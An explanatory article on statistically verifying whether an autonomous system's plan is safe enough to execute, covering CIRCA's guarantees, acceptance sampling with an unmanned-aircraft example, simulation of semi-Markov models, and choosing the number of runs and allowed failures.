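# Statistical checks on whether an autonomous system's plan is safe enough to execute

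## Why a generated plan needs a statistical check

A statistical check on a plan is a procedure for deciding, from a limited number of trial executions, whether an autonomous system should carry the plan out. A *plan* here means a control policy, a rule that says which action to take in each state. Robots and unmanned aircraft can generate such plans themselves, often by heuristic search, which does not guarantee that a plan is safe. Sometimes a plan's safety can be proved. When no proof is available, one can execute the plan many times, usually in simulation, and accept or reject it based on how often it fails. Because the number of failures depends partly on chance, the check will sometimes reject a safe plan and sometimes accept a dangerous one. The statistical work is mostly in keeping both errors rare with a practical number of trials.

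Two programs divide the work. The *planner* takes a set of objectives and a description of the environment, and produces a candidate plan. The *verifier* takes that candidate together with some safety constraints and decides whether it is safe enough to execute. A rejected plan goes back to the planner along with the verifier's result, which can steer the revision. Goldman, Musliner and Pelican built a loop of this kind without any statistics in it: in *Model-based Verification for Automatic Synthesis of Real-time Controllers* they describe an algorithm that assembles a controller piece by piece, checks each partial controller, and uses information from a failed check to direct the search for a better one. (Testing candidate after candidate also gives a bad plan more chances to slip through, which is a problem of its own.)

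The statistical version comes from *Probabilistic plan verification through acceptance sampling* (Younes and Musliner, 2002), which includes a small example about an unmanned aircraft. The aircraft flies its normal path until a radar threat appears, which can happen at any time. It may then be hit, but no sooner than 120 time units after the threat appears. The plan consists of two actions. Under threat, the aircraft begins evasive flight, which takes effect after 25 to 50 time units. On the evasive path, it shakes off the threat after another 50 to 100 units and then returns to its normal path. The problem is to decide whether this plan is safe enough to fly.

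### The absolute guarantee

Before 2002, the question was whether a plan could fail at all. Younes and Musliner were extending the Cooperative Intelligent Real-Time Control Architecture (CIRCA), which was built to produce plans that could not fail. *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans* (Musliner, Durfee and Shin, 1995) describes how CIRCA models the world as a graph of states, some of them failures, joined by three kinds of transition. *Events* happen to the system and can occur the instant it enters a state. *Temporal transitions* represent processes that need at least some minimum time, such as a part travelling to the end of a conveyor belt. *Actions* are what the system does, and each has a worst-case delay that the designers know in advance.

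In CIRCA, a plan is safe if no sequence of transitions leads from a starting state to a failure state. The planner achieves this through *preemption*. One transition preempts another out of the same state when its longest possible delay is shorter than the other's shortest possible delay, so it always happens first. The planner can then delete the preempted transition from the graph. It can also delete any non-starting state that no remaining transition leads into, along with every transition out of that state. If these deletions remove all the failure states, the plan avoids failure in every history the model allows.

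In one of the paper's examples, a robot arm packs parts from a conveyor. One of the arm's reactions checks for a rectangular part in the gripper at least every 11.2 seconds and needs at most 2.7 seconds to check and act. In the worst case, the part becomes ready just after a check has begun, so the reaction misses it until the next cycle and takes effect 11.2 + 2.7 = 13.9 seconds after the part is ready. The reaction therefore preempts any failure that takes longer than 13.9 seconds to occur.

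CIRCA's designers deliberately left probabilities out of its model. Musliner and Krebsbach (1996) argued in *Planning for Murphy's Law* that the planner must block every path to a catastrophic failure, however unlikely. Their working assumption was "Anything bad that can happen will happen, at the worst possible time." If a gripper might drop its load, the model includes both outcomes without assigning them probabilities, and the plan must be safe in either case.

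CIRCA runs the current plan on one subsystem while another searches for the next plan. Because the current plan is guaranteed to keep the system safe indefinitely, the search can take as long as necessary. Musliner and colleagues acknowledged that the guarantee is only as good as the model of the environment. They defended it by comparing it to an error-correcting network protocol, which corrects only known kinds of error but is still worth having when the data matter.

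### Where the guarantee runs out

An event's shortest possible delay is zero, and no action has a longest delay below zero, so no action can preempt an event. If an event leads directly from some state to failure, every plan that can reach that state is unsafe, however rare the event. Musliner and colleagues acknowledged that no system can guarantee safety in a world with instantaneous transitions to failure, and that their method applies only where the agent always has some minimum time to react. The method therefore does not apply to an aircraft that might hit a bird at any moment.

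The evasive-flight plan fails the test less obviously, since no event in it leads directly to failure. In the first threatened state, the evasive action takes at most 50 time units and a hit needs at least 120, so the action preempts the hit. But the time already spent under threat still counts after the aircraft turns. If the turn took 50 units, a hit is possible after another 70, while getting clear of the threat may take 100. A failure state is therefore reachable, and the old rule rejects the plan.

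It would reject the plan even if that combination of delays occurred only once in a million flights. The original model represents only that an event may happen and how soon. Younes and Musliner write that such a model cannot distinguish rain that delays a tennis match at Wimbledon from lightning that strikes a player.

To fix this, they attached a probability distribution to the delay of every transition. This gives a plan a *failure probability*, p, which is the chance that one execution reaches a failure state within a stated time limit. The user sets a *failure threshold*, θ, which is the highest acceptable failure probability. Setting θ to zero restores the old rule. With θ above zero, a plan may contain an event that leads straight to failure, provided that the event is rare enough or that the system seldom enters the state where it can occur. Their verifier accepted the evasive-flight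 plan with θ = 0.05 and a time limit of 200 units.

The time limit matters as much as the threshold, so a failure probability of 5 percent means little unless the reader knows how long the flight is. This plan's failure probability is exactly zero with a limit below 120 units, because no hit can come that early, and it approaches 1 as the limit grows.

Younes and Musliner considered situations where a guaranteed plan would take more resources than the system has, or where nobody can eliminate the chance of failure. Insisting on a threshold of θ = 0 then leaves the system with no acceptable plan, and an aircraft already in the air still has to do something. Musliner and colleagues had earlier argued that the world's unpredictability is no excuse for adding to the odds of failure by not even trying for a guarantee, which seems right if a guaranteed plan exists and the planner can find it. The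 1995 paper also allowed that, when CIRCA could not guarantee everything, knowing which failures were likely might help it choose what to leave unguaranteed.

The threshold creates a new difficulty because someone has to find out whether p is below it. A program can calculate the answer exactly for some restricted classes of model. But in the CIRCA model, the time left before a hit depends on what happened in earlier states, and Younes and Musliner warn that an exact calculation may be impossible. Simulation works for any model a computer can run, but it yields a finite number of runs, each scored as failed or not failed, so p itself stays unknown.

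### A method from the factory

Telephone engineers had faced the same problem decades earlier. The Bell System bought and made parts in large lots, and inspecting every piece was often too expensive, or pointless where the test destroyed the piece. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, proposed inspecting a random sample from each lot and passing the lot if the number of defective pieces did not exceed a fixed acceptance number. In their example, lots of 1,000 pieces normally contain 1 percent defectives, and a lot with 5 percent should have only a one-in-ten chance of passing. Their plan for this case is to inspect 130 pieces and allow up to three defectives. They later dated the idea to 1924. The practice, now called *acceptance sampling*, spread during the Second World War because armies needed some assurance about the quality of huge quantities of material. Dodge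 chaired the committee that prepared the American wartime standards for quality control, according to the American Society for Quality's profile *Harold F. Dodge*. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) recounts how the wartime inspection system evolved into Military Standard 105D.

The method can be applied to plans by treating the plan as the lot, each run as an inspected piece, and each failure as a defect. Dodge and Romig required the pieces in a lot to be made under the same conditions and the sample to be random. Similarly, every run must use the same plan and the same model, with fresh random draws for the delays.

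The analogy with lot inspection is imperfect because a lot is finite. When a sample in the Bell procedure contained too many defects, inspectors checked the rest of the lot and replaced every defective piece. Nobody can check all the possible executions of a plan, so a rejected plan goes back to the planner. Dodge and Romig (1941) point out in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* that their theory uses the number of defects only to decide what to do next, not to estimate the quality of the lot. A verifier built on acceptance sampling likewise decides whether to accept the plan, and it can often do so long before it has a precise estimate of p.

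Plan verification also influenced research outside planning. Younes and Simmons (2006) say their work on statistical model checking began as an effort to verify plans. Statistical model checking uses sampled runs to test whether a formally stated property holds with a required probability.

### Two errors and what they cost

No finite number of runs lets the verifier accept every plan with p at or below the threshold θ and reject all the others. Suppose θ = 0.05 and a test accepts a plan with p = 0.0500 ninety-five times in a hundred. A plan with p = 0.0501 should be rejected, but it produces almost exactly the same pattern of failures, so the test accepts it nearly as often. Younes and Musliner therefore put a margin δ on each side of the threshold. Between θ0 = θ − δ and θ1 = θ + δ lies the *indifference region*, where the user does not much mind whether the plan is accepted or rejected.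 In the evasive-flight example, θ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, so the region runs from 0.04 to 0.06. Outside the region, the verifier can correctly accept, wrongly accept, correctly reject or wrongly reject a plan.

| True failure probability of the plan | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| θ0 or less (safe enough) | Correct: the system has a usable plan | Error, with probability at most α |
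| θ1 or more (too dangerous) | Error, with probability at most β | Correct: the plan goes back for revision |

The bound α is the *producer's risk*, the largest allowed probability of rejecting a plan whose failure probability is θ0 or less. The bound β is the *consumer's risk*, the largest allowed probability of accepting a plan whose failure probability is θ1 or more. The names come from Dodge and Romig and suit factory inspection, where rejecting a good lot hurts the producer and accepting a bad one hurts the consumer.

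An autonomous vehicle bears the consequences of both errors, but those consequences are very different. Rejecting a safe plan causes delay, because the planner has to search again and the verifier has to test again. How much the delay matters depends on whether the vehicle can wait safely. Musliner and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that can stop in a corridor and wait. An aircraft under a radar threat may not be able to wait, and if the next plan comes too late, rejecting a good one may have caused the loss of the aircraft. Accepting a dangerous plan raises the chance of an accident, though a plan that fails with probability p = 0.06 still succeeds on about 94 flights in 100. Younes and Musliner set both risks at 0.05 in their example, but the method does not require them to be equal. A vehicle that can safely wait has good reason to set the risk of accepting a dangerous plan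 (β) much lower than the risk of rejecting a safe one (α).

The consumer's risk, β, is the chance that a dangerous plan is accepted when submitted, but it is easily misread as the chance that an accepted plan is dangerous. Dodge and Romig wrote in 1929 that a consumer would prefer a limit on the proportion of *delivered* lots that are bad, but that this proportion depends on how many bad lots the producer submits, which the inspector may not know. They therefore limited the chance that a submitted bad lot is accepted. For plans, the difference can be large. Suppose a planner produces 90 dangerous plans and 10 that are safe enough, and a verifier makes as many errors as it is allowed, accepting 5 percent of the dangerous plans and rejecting 5 percent of the safe ones. On average it accepts 4.5 dangerous plans and 9.5 safe ones, so about a third of the accepted plans are dangerous even though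 β is only 0.05.

The symbols can also mislead, because the meaning of α depends on the null hypothesis. Statisticians usually write α for the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. Younes and Musliner take "the plan is safe enough" as the null hypothesis, so their α limits the rejection of safe plans. In the slides for their talk, they call this error a false negative and the acceptance of a dangerous plan a false positive, where "positive" means that the verifier has declared the plan safe. Other authors start from the more cautious null hypothesis that the plan is unsafe. Rejecting the null hypothesis then means accepting the plan, so α and β swap roles, and α limits the acceptance of dangerous plans. A value of α = 0.01 can thus mean either that a safe plan has at most a 1% chance of being rejected or that a dangerous plan has at most a 1% chance of being accepted.

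## Simulating a plan to obtain pass-or-fail runs

Before a verifier can limit α and β, it needs runs and a way to score each one as failed or not failed. It usually simulates the runs. The plan specifies only what the system does in each state, and how a run unfolds also depends on the environment, so the simulator needs a model that combines the plan with the environment.

### Plan and environment as one random process

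Younes and Musliner begin with a model of the environment that contains no actions. It keeps CIRCA's states, events and temporal transitions, and adds a probability that the world starts in each state. Each transition is *enabled* (able to occur) only in certain states, and its delay distribution gives the chance that it occurs within a given time of becoming enabled. The plan then adds actions, which also have delay distributions. The combination is a random process, so two runs of the same plan can differ, but the model determines how likely each course of events is.

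An event can occur at any moment, so Younes and Musliner suggest an exponential distribution for its delay. Under that distribution, the chance that the event occurs in the next instant does not depend on how long the system has already waited. For a temporal transition, they add a fixed minimum to an exponential delay. An action has a worst-case delay, so it needs a distribution with an upper end, such as a uniform one. The evasive-flight example has five states, counting failure, and five transitions:

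| Transition | Enabled in | Delay | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar threat (event) | Normal path, no threat | Exponential, mean 150 | Normal path, threat |
| Begin evasion (action) | Normal path, threat | Uniform, 25 to 50 | Evasive path, threat |
| Hit (temporal) | Normal path, threat; evasive path, threat | 120 plus exponential, mean 50 | Failure |
| Safe (temporal) | Evasive path, threat | Uniform, 50 to 100 | Evasive path, no threat |
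| End evasion (action) | Evasive path, no threat | Uniform, 25 to 50 | Normal path, no threat |

The original notation is Exp(150) and Exp(50). The numbers must be means, since at a rate of 150 per time unit a threat would occur almost instantly. The time limit is 200 units.

### Clocks that keep running

The hit is a single transition enabled in two states, so the time already spent under threat still counts after the aircraft turns. This kind of model is called a *generalized semi-Markov process*, which Klaus Matthes introduced in 1962.

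The process works like a set of countdown clocks. When a transition becomes enabled, its clock starts at a randomly drawn delay. The first clock to reach zero determines which transition occurs, and the process moves to a new state. Other transitions that are still enabled keep their remaining time. Newly enabled transitions get fresh clocks, and so does the transition that just occurred, if it is enabled again. The process discards the clocks of transitions that are no longer enabled. In a network example from *Dealing with Zero Density Using Piecewise Phase-type Approximation* (2014), an error loses a packet after 7.2 time units, and the timeout clock has 2.8 units left when the process enters its "lost" state.

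*Approximate reasoning for real-time probabilistic processes* explains the name "semi-Markov". The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and the transition that occurs. It is "semi" because the delays can follow any distribution, not just the exponential.

The carrying over of clocks can also be put as a formula. If F(t) is the probability that a delay is at most t, and the clock has already run for u time units, then the chance that the transition occurs within the next t units is

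1 − (1 − F(u + t)) / (1 − F(u)).

For an exponential delay, this probability equals F(t) for every u, so a simulator could redraw an exponential clock at every state change without altering any probabilities. The same isn't true of the hit, because after 45 units under threat its remaining delay has fallen from 120 plus an exponential time to 75 plus an exponential time.

Redrawing the hit clock when the aircraft turns would make the analysis useless, because the simulated plan could never fail. A hit would then take at least 120 more units, and the aircraft always gets clear within 100. If the clock keeps running, the chance that any one threat ends in a hit is about 6.2 percent, calculated from the distributions in the table.

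### One run, step by step

Younes and Musliner's simulation procedure, with one correction explained below, goes as follows:

1. Set the time to zero and draw a starting state.
2. Draw a delay for every transition enabled in that state, and start its clock.
3. Record a visit to the current state. If it is a failure state, stop and score the run as failed. If no transition is enabled, stop and score it as not failed.
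4. Find the clock with the least time left. If it would run out after the time limit, stop and score the run as not failed.
5. Otherwise, advance the time by that amount and move to the next state. Carry over or discard the old clocks, draw the new ones, and return to step 3.

To draw a delay, a program can take a random number U between 0 and 1 and find the delay t at which F(t) = U. For the radar threat this gives t = −150 ln(1 − U), so U = 0.0645 puts the threat at time 10. If all the distributions are continuous, two clocks should never run out at the same moment, but computers round numbers, so ties can happen. Younes and Musliner suggest breaking them at random. Besides helping to score the run, the recorded visits show the planner which states the plan is likely to reach and where further planning effort would be worthwhile.

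Step 3 corrects the rule printed in 2002, which stops a run in any state where no *action* is enabled. The aircraft starts on its normal path with no threat, and the plan has no action for it there. Followed literally, the printed rule would end every run at time zero, and no plan with such a first state could fail. This seems to be a slip, because the paper's simulations continue past that state and some fail. Younes (2005), in *Verification and Planning for Stochastic Processes with Asynchronous Events*, continues the simulation as long as any transition at all is enabled, and the steps above follow that version.

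Here is a failed run worked by hand:

| Time | State | Time left on each clock | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal path, no threat | Threat 10 | Threat appears at 10 |
| 10 | Normal path, threat | Begin evasion 45, hit 125 | Evasion takes effect at 55 |
| 55 | Evasive path, threat | Hit 80 (carried over), safe 95 (new) | Hit at 135 |
| 135 | Failure | None | Run stops, scored as failed |

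The aircraft would have been clear of the threat at time 150, which is 15 units too late.

The delays in Younes and Musliner's slides give an example of a run that does not fail. The threat appears after 41.9 units, and the evasive action takes another 45.8, so the aircraft is on its evasive path at 87.7. It escapes the threat 93.5 units later, at 181.2. The hit clock must therefore have started above 139.3, the total time under threat. The clock for returning to the normal path now reads 43.4 and would run out at 224.6, which is past the limit of 200, so the simulator stops and scores the run as not failed.

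### What the time limit does to the answer

The slides also include a failed run in which the hit comes at time 185. With any limit below 185, the same run would have counted as safe.

With the limit at 200, only threats that appear in the first 80 units can produce a hit in time. A second threat can't, because getting through the first and back onto the normal path takes at least 100 units. This makes the example simple enough to calculate p directly from the distributions. It is about 0.9 percent with a limit of 150 and about 2.4 percent with a limit of 200.

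Beyond that, repeated threats raise the failure probability, which passes the threshold of θ = 0.05 at a limit between 300 and 350 units. After ten threats, which would take around 3,000 units, the chance of at least one hit is about 47 percent, and every further threat raises it. So the same plan can be acceptable for a short flight but unacceptable for a long patrol. Younes and Musliner assume that the application supplies a natural limit, and they left how sensitive p is to that limit for later work.

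### Richer failure conditions

So far, a run fails if it reaches a failure state within the time limit. Some requirements also concern the order of events or what must remain true along the way. These can be written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a process unfolds. Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, use a version called continuous stochastic logic. Its main operator is a time-limited "until", which means that A holds until B becomes true and that B becomes true within t time units.

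Suppose an aircraft must reach its base within 300 time units and keep a minimum fuel reserve until it gets there. A is then "the reserve is intact" and B is "the aircraft is at its base". The run passes if the aircraft reaches the base in time with its reserve intact throughout. It fails as soon as the fuel drops below the reserve, even if the aircraft would still have reached the base. The simulator can stop the run when the aircraft reaches the base, the fuel drops below the reserve or the time runs out. The example of an aircraft that may be hit is the simplest case, where A is always true and B is "the aircraft has been hit". In that example the statement describes an outcome to avoid, so its probability must be at most 0.05.

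Some earlier logics for random processes could require only that something happen with probability one or with probability above zero. Younes points out that a telephone company cannot realistically guarantee that no call is ever dropped, and that promising only that a call might get through is not enough. With a probability threshold, the company can require that the chance of losing a call within 60 minutes be at most 0.01.

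The logic also allows one probability requirement inside another, such as "at every moment of the flight, the chance of still getting home is at least 0.9". This is much harder to check by sampling, because to decide whether a single run passes, the verifier has to start further simulations from the states along it, and their results can also be wrong. If the outer question needs 500 runs and each inner question needs 200, Younes and Simmons estimate the total as the product, 100,000. Legay and Delahaye (2010) add in *Statistical Model Checking* that the known methods for nested requirements work only when the future depends on the current state alone. In the aircraft example, the future also depends on how long the threat has been present.

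### What the tests need from the runs

The statistical tests assume that each run fails with the same probability p, independently of the other runs. This assumption is accurate only if several conditions hold.

The runs have to be independent, which takes care to ensure when several computers share the work. Younes warns that giving each machine a different seed for its random-number generator may not be enough, because the seed only selects a starting point in the generator's sequence. He recommends a scheme that gives each machine a different generator. The order in which results arrive can also bias the check. In about a quarter of the aircraft's runs, no threat appears before time 200, so these runs finish after a single draw. If the verifier counts results as they arrive and can stop early, the early results will include too many of these quick successes, and it may accept a plan it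 should have rejected. Younes prevents this by fixing the order of counting in advance and holding back any result that arrives before its turn.

All the runs must also test the same plan. The plan may react to events during a run, but its rule for reacting must stay the same across runs. If the planner changes the plan after 100 runs, those runs don't count towards the verdict on the new version, because it may have a different failure probability.

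It must be possible to classify each run as a pass or a fail after a finite amount of simulation. A time limit, as in "the aircraft is hit within 200 units", is nearly always enough to ensure this. Without one, as in "the aircraft is eventually hit", a run with no hit so far might still produce one later. However, Younes shows that the model must also rule out infinitely many transitions in a finite time. In his example, the waits between transitions tend to shrink so quickly that, with a probability of at least 0.84, infinitely many transitions occur within one time unit. A simulator would never reach the time limit in such a run. This problem cannot arise in ordinary Markov models with finitely many states.

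Finally, the model must not leave any choices open. The plan settles what the system does, and the delay distributions settle when things happen. The older CIRCA model gave only a shortest and a longest delay, which is not enough to define p. In the aircraft example, suppose the designers know only that evasion takes between 25 and 50 units to begin. If it always takes 25, the failure probability at the 200-unit limit is about 0.2 percent. If it always takes 50, it is about 5.6 percent, which is above the threshold. A programmer who fills the gap with a uniform distribution gets 2.4 percent, but that number comes partly from the programmer's assumption. Legay and Delahaye accordingly warn against using the method on models that mix random behaviour with unresolved choices. (Whether the chosen distributions match the real world is a separate problem.)

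### Why large models are still affordable

The number of possible states grows very quickly as a model becomes more detailed. Ten additional yes-or-no features can multiply it by 1,024. According to Younes, numerical methods that calculate p exactly take time roughly proportional to the number of states. A simulator, however, deals only with the states that a run passes through. An aircraft run has at most seven transitions in 200 units, even if the model contains a million other states that the aircraft never enters.

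A run takes more computation when more transitions fit into the time limit, which happens when delays are short compared with the limit. Each step can also become slower as the model gains more transitions, because the simulator has more clocks to manage. Younes and Musliner's version does work for every state in the model only when it clears the record of visits at the start of a run, and that record needs just one bit per state.

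The simulator works directly from the model's description, without listing all the states or building the whole model in memory. For this reason, PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking*, a manual page for a program that analyses probabilistic models, recommends sampling for very large models. This approach has made it practical to check detailed models of robots. *AS2FM* (2025) applies statistical model checking to full models of control systems built with ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, and leaves support for more complex environment models to future work.

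## Fixed-size tests: how many runs, and how many failures to allow

The simplest test fixes the number of runs in advance. The verifier makes n runs and accepts the plan if at most c of them fail. Statisticians call the pair (n, c) a *sampling plan*. For example, Dodge and Romig's rule, which allowed up to three defectives in 130 pieces, is the sampling plan (130, 3). To choose n and c, the verifier needs the two ends of the indifference region, θ0 and θ1, and the two risks, α and β.

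### The probability of accepting a plan

Because the runs are independent, any particular sequence of n runs with k failures has probability p^k (1 − p)^(n − k). Many different sequences contain k failures, one for each way of choosing which k runs fail, and C(n, k) is the number of ways. Adding up the cases the verifier would accept gives the probability of acceptance:

L(p) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from 0 to c.

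This is the binomial distribution, summed from 0 to c failures. For example, if p = 0.04, then 50 runs contain no failures with probability 0.13 and exactly one with probability 0.27. The sampling plan (50, 1) therefore accepts the system's plan about 40 percent of the time. The formula doesn't depend on what the system's plan does or how large the model is, so an aircraft plan and a factory robot's plan with the same p have the same chance of passing.

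The two error bounds become two inequalities:

- L(θ0) ≥ 1 − α, which limits the producer's risk;
- L(θ1) ≤ β, which limits the consumer's risk.

Because L(p) falls as p rises, these two points are enough. A plan with p below θ0 passes more often than one at θ0, and a plan with p above θ1 passes less often than one at θ1.

Many pairs (n, c) satisfy both inequalities, and the verifier wants the one with the fewest runs. A program can find it by starting at c = 0 and looking for the smallest n that satisfies the second inequality. If the first inequality also holds, the search is over, and otherwise the program raises c by one and tries again. Here are some of the steps for the evasive-flight settings, θ0 = 0.04, θ1 = 0.06 and α = β = 0.05:

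| Failures allowed (c) | Fewest runs that keep the consumer's risk within 5% | Chance of rejecting a plan with p = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 86% |
| 1 | 78 | 82% |
| 5 | 173 | 69% |
| 20 | 480 | 37% |
| 40 | 862 | 15% |
| 63 | 1,288 | 4.8% |

The search ends at 1288 runs with up to 63 failures allowed. Every row gives the same protection against a plan with p = 0.06. The extra runs in the lower rows only make the verifier less likely to reject good plans.

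Shortcuts for choosing the number of runs and the failure limit can miss the smallest pair that meets both error bounds. Younes's *Acceptance Sampling and its Use in Probabilistic Verification* treats the search as an optimisation problem to be solved numerically. In his example, θ0 = 0.5, θ1 = 0.7, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, and his answer amounts to 32 runs with at most 18 failures. But adding up the binomial terms shows that 30 runs with at most 17 failures also meet both bounds.

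### The operating characteristic curve

A graph of L(p) against p is called the *operating characteristic curve* of the sampling plan. It shows how likely a plan is to pass the test at each failure probability p. For (1288, 63), the curve starts at 1 when p = 0, since a plan that never fails always passes. It stays almost flat until p is a little above 0.03, then drops steeply. The probability of acceptance is about 95 percent at p = 0.04, 77 percent at 0.045, 46 percent at 0.05, 19 percent at 0.055 and 5 percent at 0.06. By 0.07 it is about one in a thousand. The evasive-flight plan, with p of about 0.024, is on the flat part at the left and passes practically every time.

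Ideally, the curve L(p) would be 1 up to the threshold θ and 0 beyond it. In his slides, Younes draws a slightly more forgiving version, which drops from 1 − α to β exactly at θ, and labels it "Unrealistic!" It is unrealistic because L(p) is a polynomial in p and cannot jump. If the verifier must accept every plan above θ with probability at most β, then by continuity L(θ) is also at most β. But a plan exactly at θ counts as acceptable, so L(θ) must be at least 1 − α. Both can hold only if α + β is at least 1.

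Younes and Musliner state in a footnote that the best case is α = 1 − β. If α is 0.05, β can't be lower than 0.95. Extra runs don't help, because they make the curve steeper but never vertical. A verifier could match that performance without simulating anything, by accepting each plan with probability 0.95.

The indifference region solves this by letting the curve fall between θ0 and θ1, where neither bound applies. The (1288, 63) test accepts a plan with p = 0.055 almost one time in five, even though that plan is worse than the stated threshold of 0.05.

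### What precision costs

An approximation shows where the runs go. When n is large, the number of failures roughly follows a normal distribution with mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). The limit c has to be far enough above the mean for a plan at θ0 and far enough below the mean for a plan at θ1. Let z_α be the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability α, so that z_α = 1.645 for α = 0.05, and define z_β in the same way. Then c must satisfy

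nθ0 + z_α √(nθ0(1 − θ0)) = c = nθ1 − z_β √(nθ1(1 − θ1)),

and solving for n gives

n ≈ [(z_α √(θ0(1 − θ0)) + z_β √(θ1(1 − θ1))) / (θ1 − θ0)]².

For the evasive-flight settings, the two square roots are 0.196 and 0.237. The numerator is 1.645 × 0.433 = 0.713 and the denominator is 0.02, so n is about 1,271 and c is about 62. The exact n is slightly larger because c has to be a whole number. With n = 1,270 and c = 62, the producer's risk is about 5.05 percent, just over the limit, and the next value of c that works requires 1,288 runs.

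The width of the indifference region, θ1 − θ0, is in the denominator of a squared fraction, so halving the width requires about four times as many runs. This is because the gap between the two expected failure counts grows in proportion to n, while the random scatter around them grows only as √n.

The risks enter through z_α and z_β, which change slowly. The chance that a normal variable exceeds z standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2), so z² grows roughly like 2 ln(1/α). The number of runs is proportional to z² when the two risks are equal, so it grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. The approximation gives these figures:

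| θ0 | θ1 | α | β | Runs, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1,270 |
| 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5,130 |
| 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 128,500 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 2,790 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 4,490 |

Narrowing the region tenfold multiplies the number of runs by about a hundred, whereas cutting the consumer's risk β fiftyfold only slightly more than doubles it. If a run takes a tenth of a second, that reduction in risk adds about two and a half minutes. A user worried about accepting dangerous plans should therefore lower β before narrowing the region.

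Factory examples can understate how many runs a narrow region between θ0 and θ1 requires. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* uses a lot of 500 items with θ0 = 0.05, α = 0.05 and β = 0.20. Moving θ1 from 0.15 to 0.08 raises the sample from 51 items to 226. Inspecting 226 items, nearly half the lot, leaves much less to be uncertain about. A simulator has no fixed lot because it can always produce another run, so the normal approximation gives about 380 runs for the second case.

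### Allowing no failures

The first row of the search table is a popular rule on its own: run the plan n times and reject it if anything goes wrong. With c = 0 the binomial sum has a single term, L(p) = (1 − p)^n, so the second inequality becomes (1 − θ1)^n ≤ β. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − θ1).

The inequality reverses because ln(1 − θ1) is negative. For θ1 = 0.06 and β = 0.05, the right-hand side is 48.4, so 49 runs are enough. This is far fewer than 1,288, and the bound on accepting dangerous plans is just as valid.

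The rule does not limit the producer's risk, however. A plan with p = 0.04 gets through 49 runs without a failure with probability 0.96^49, or about 0.14, so the verifier rejects it about 86 percent of the time. Even the evasive-flight plan, which fails less than half as often as the threshold allows, would be rejected about 70 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of the time, a plan would need a failure probability of about 0.001, one-fiftieth of the user's threshold of 0.05, so the rule is in effect much stricter than the user intended.

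Engineers who expect such a test may build in more margin than the requirement calls for. *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, by Hanson and Beard, describes this at NASA, where engineers use simulated flights to verify that a rocket meets its requirements. Hanson and Beard write that keeping the consumer's risk low typically means over-designing the vehicle, and that running a very large number of simulated flights can reduce the excess, as long as the model is right.

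European rules for measuring instruments such as water meters and taximeters show the same pattern. They let an inspector test a sample from each lot, and they refer to two quality levels, 1 percent and 7 percent defective. *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (Müller, 2019) analyses the sampling plans that official guidance had taken from an international standard. The smallest plan, (50, 0), tests 50 instruments and allows no defectives. It accepts a lot with 7 percent defectives only 2.66 percent of the time, but it rejects a lot with 1 percent defectives 39.5 percent of the time.

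Müller also calculated how quickly the producer's risk falls if the inspector tolerates a few defects. With the consumer's risk kept just under 5 percent, the producer's risk is 34.4 percent for a sample of 42 with no defects allowed, 14.1 percent for 66 with one allowed, and 5.9 percent for 88 with two allowed. Slightly more than doubling the sample therefore removes most of the unjust rejections. The aircraft example needs a far larger increase because 4 and 6 percent are much harder to tell apart than 1 and 7 percent.

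The high rejection rate came partly from the wording of the law, which requires "a probability of acceptance of 95%, with a non-conformity of less than 1%". European authorities took this to mean that a lot with exactly 1 percent defectives must pass less than 95 percent of the time, which sets a minimum for the producer's risk but no maximum. *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (Klauenberg, Müller and Elster, 2021) proposed reading it as an ordinary test with both risks at 5 percent or less. For very large lots, the smallest sampling plan is then to test 109 items and allow up to 3 defectives, which gives a producer's risk of 2.4 percent and a consumer's risk of 4.85 percent. A safety requirement for plans could cause the same problem if it gave two failure probabilities without specifying which errors they limit.

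The zero-failure rule is still useful in some cases. Müller recommends allowing no defects when the producer knows in advance that the lot is perfect, and considers it reasonable when items are cheap to make but expensive to inspect. The second case corresponds to a planner that can produce another candidate in seconds and a simulator that needs an hour per run. An aircraft with a fast simulator but little time to search for new plans should instead do the extra runs needed to allow some failures.

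Whatever values the verifier uses, it has to fix them before it sees any results. Suppose it makes 49 runs, sees one failure, and then decides to continue to 78 runs and allow one failure after all. Both sampling plans are valid separately, but a plan with p = 0.06 now has two chances to pass, and its total probability of acceptance is about 7.3 percent instead of 5. (A test can allow for looking at the results along the way, but only if its limits take those looks into account from the start.)

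### Who should choose the numbers

The formulas take θ, δ, α and β as given, and statistics can't supply them. A committee at the US National Bureau of Standards made this point in *Considerations in the Use of Sampling Plans for Effecting Compliance* (Broussalian, Farrar and colleagues, 1975), which dealt with mandatory safety standards for consumer goods, such as the flammability of children's sleepwear. They argued that choosing a sampling procedure involves policy decisions about how much evidence is needed and what kind, and that statisticians can work out the details only after someone has made those decisions.

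Broussalian and colleagues also separate the definition of an acceptable product from the procedure for judging it. They call it an error to define a good lot as one that passes the sampling procedure, because bad lots sometimes pass and good ones sometimes fail. In plan verification, θ is part of the definition of an acceptable plan, and (n, c) is part of the procedure. A verifier without time for 1,288 runs can use a weaker test, but this doesn't make a plan with p = 0.06 any safer.

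The choice of θ depends on how serious a failure would be and how often the system will execute the plan. At p = 0.05, ten independent executions have about a 40 percent chance of at least one failure. That might be tolerable for a cheap drone on a single urgent mission, but hardly for an aircraft with people on board. Younes and Musliner use θ = 0.05 to illustrate their method, not as a safety standard.

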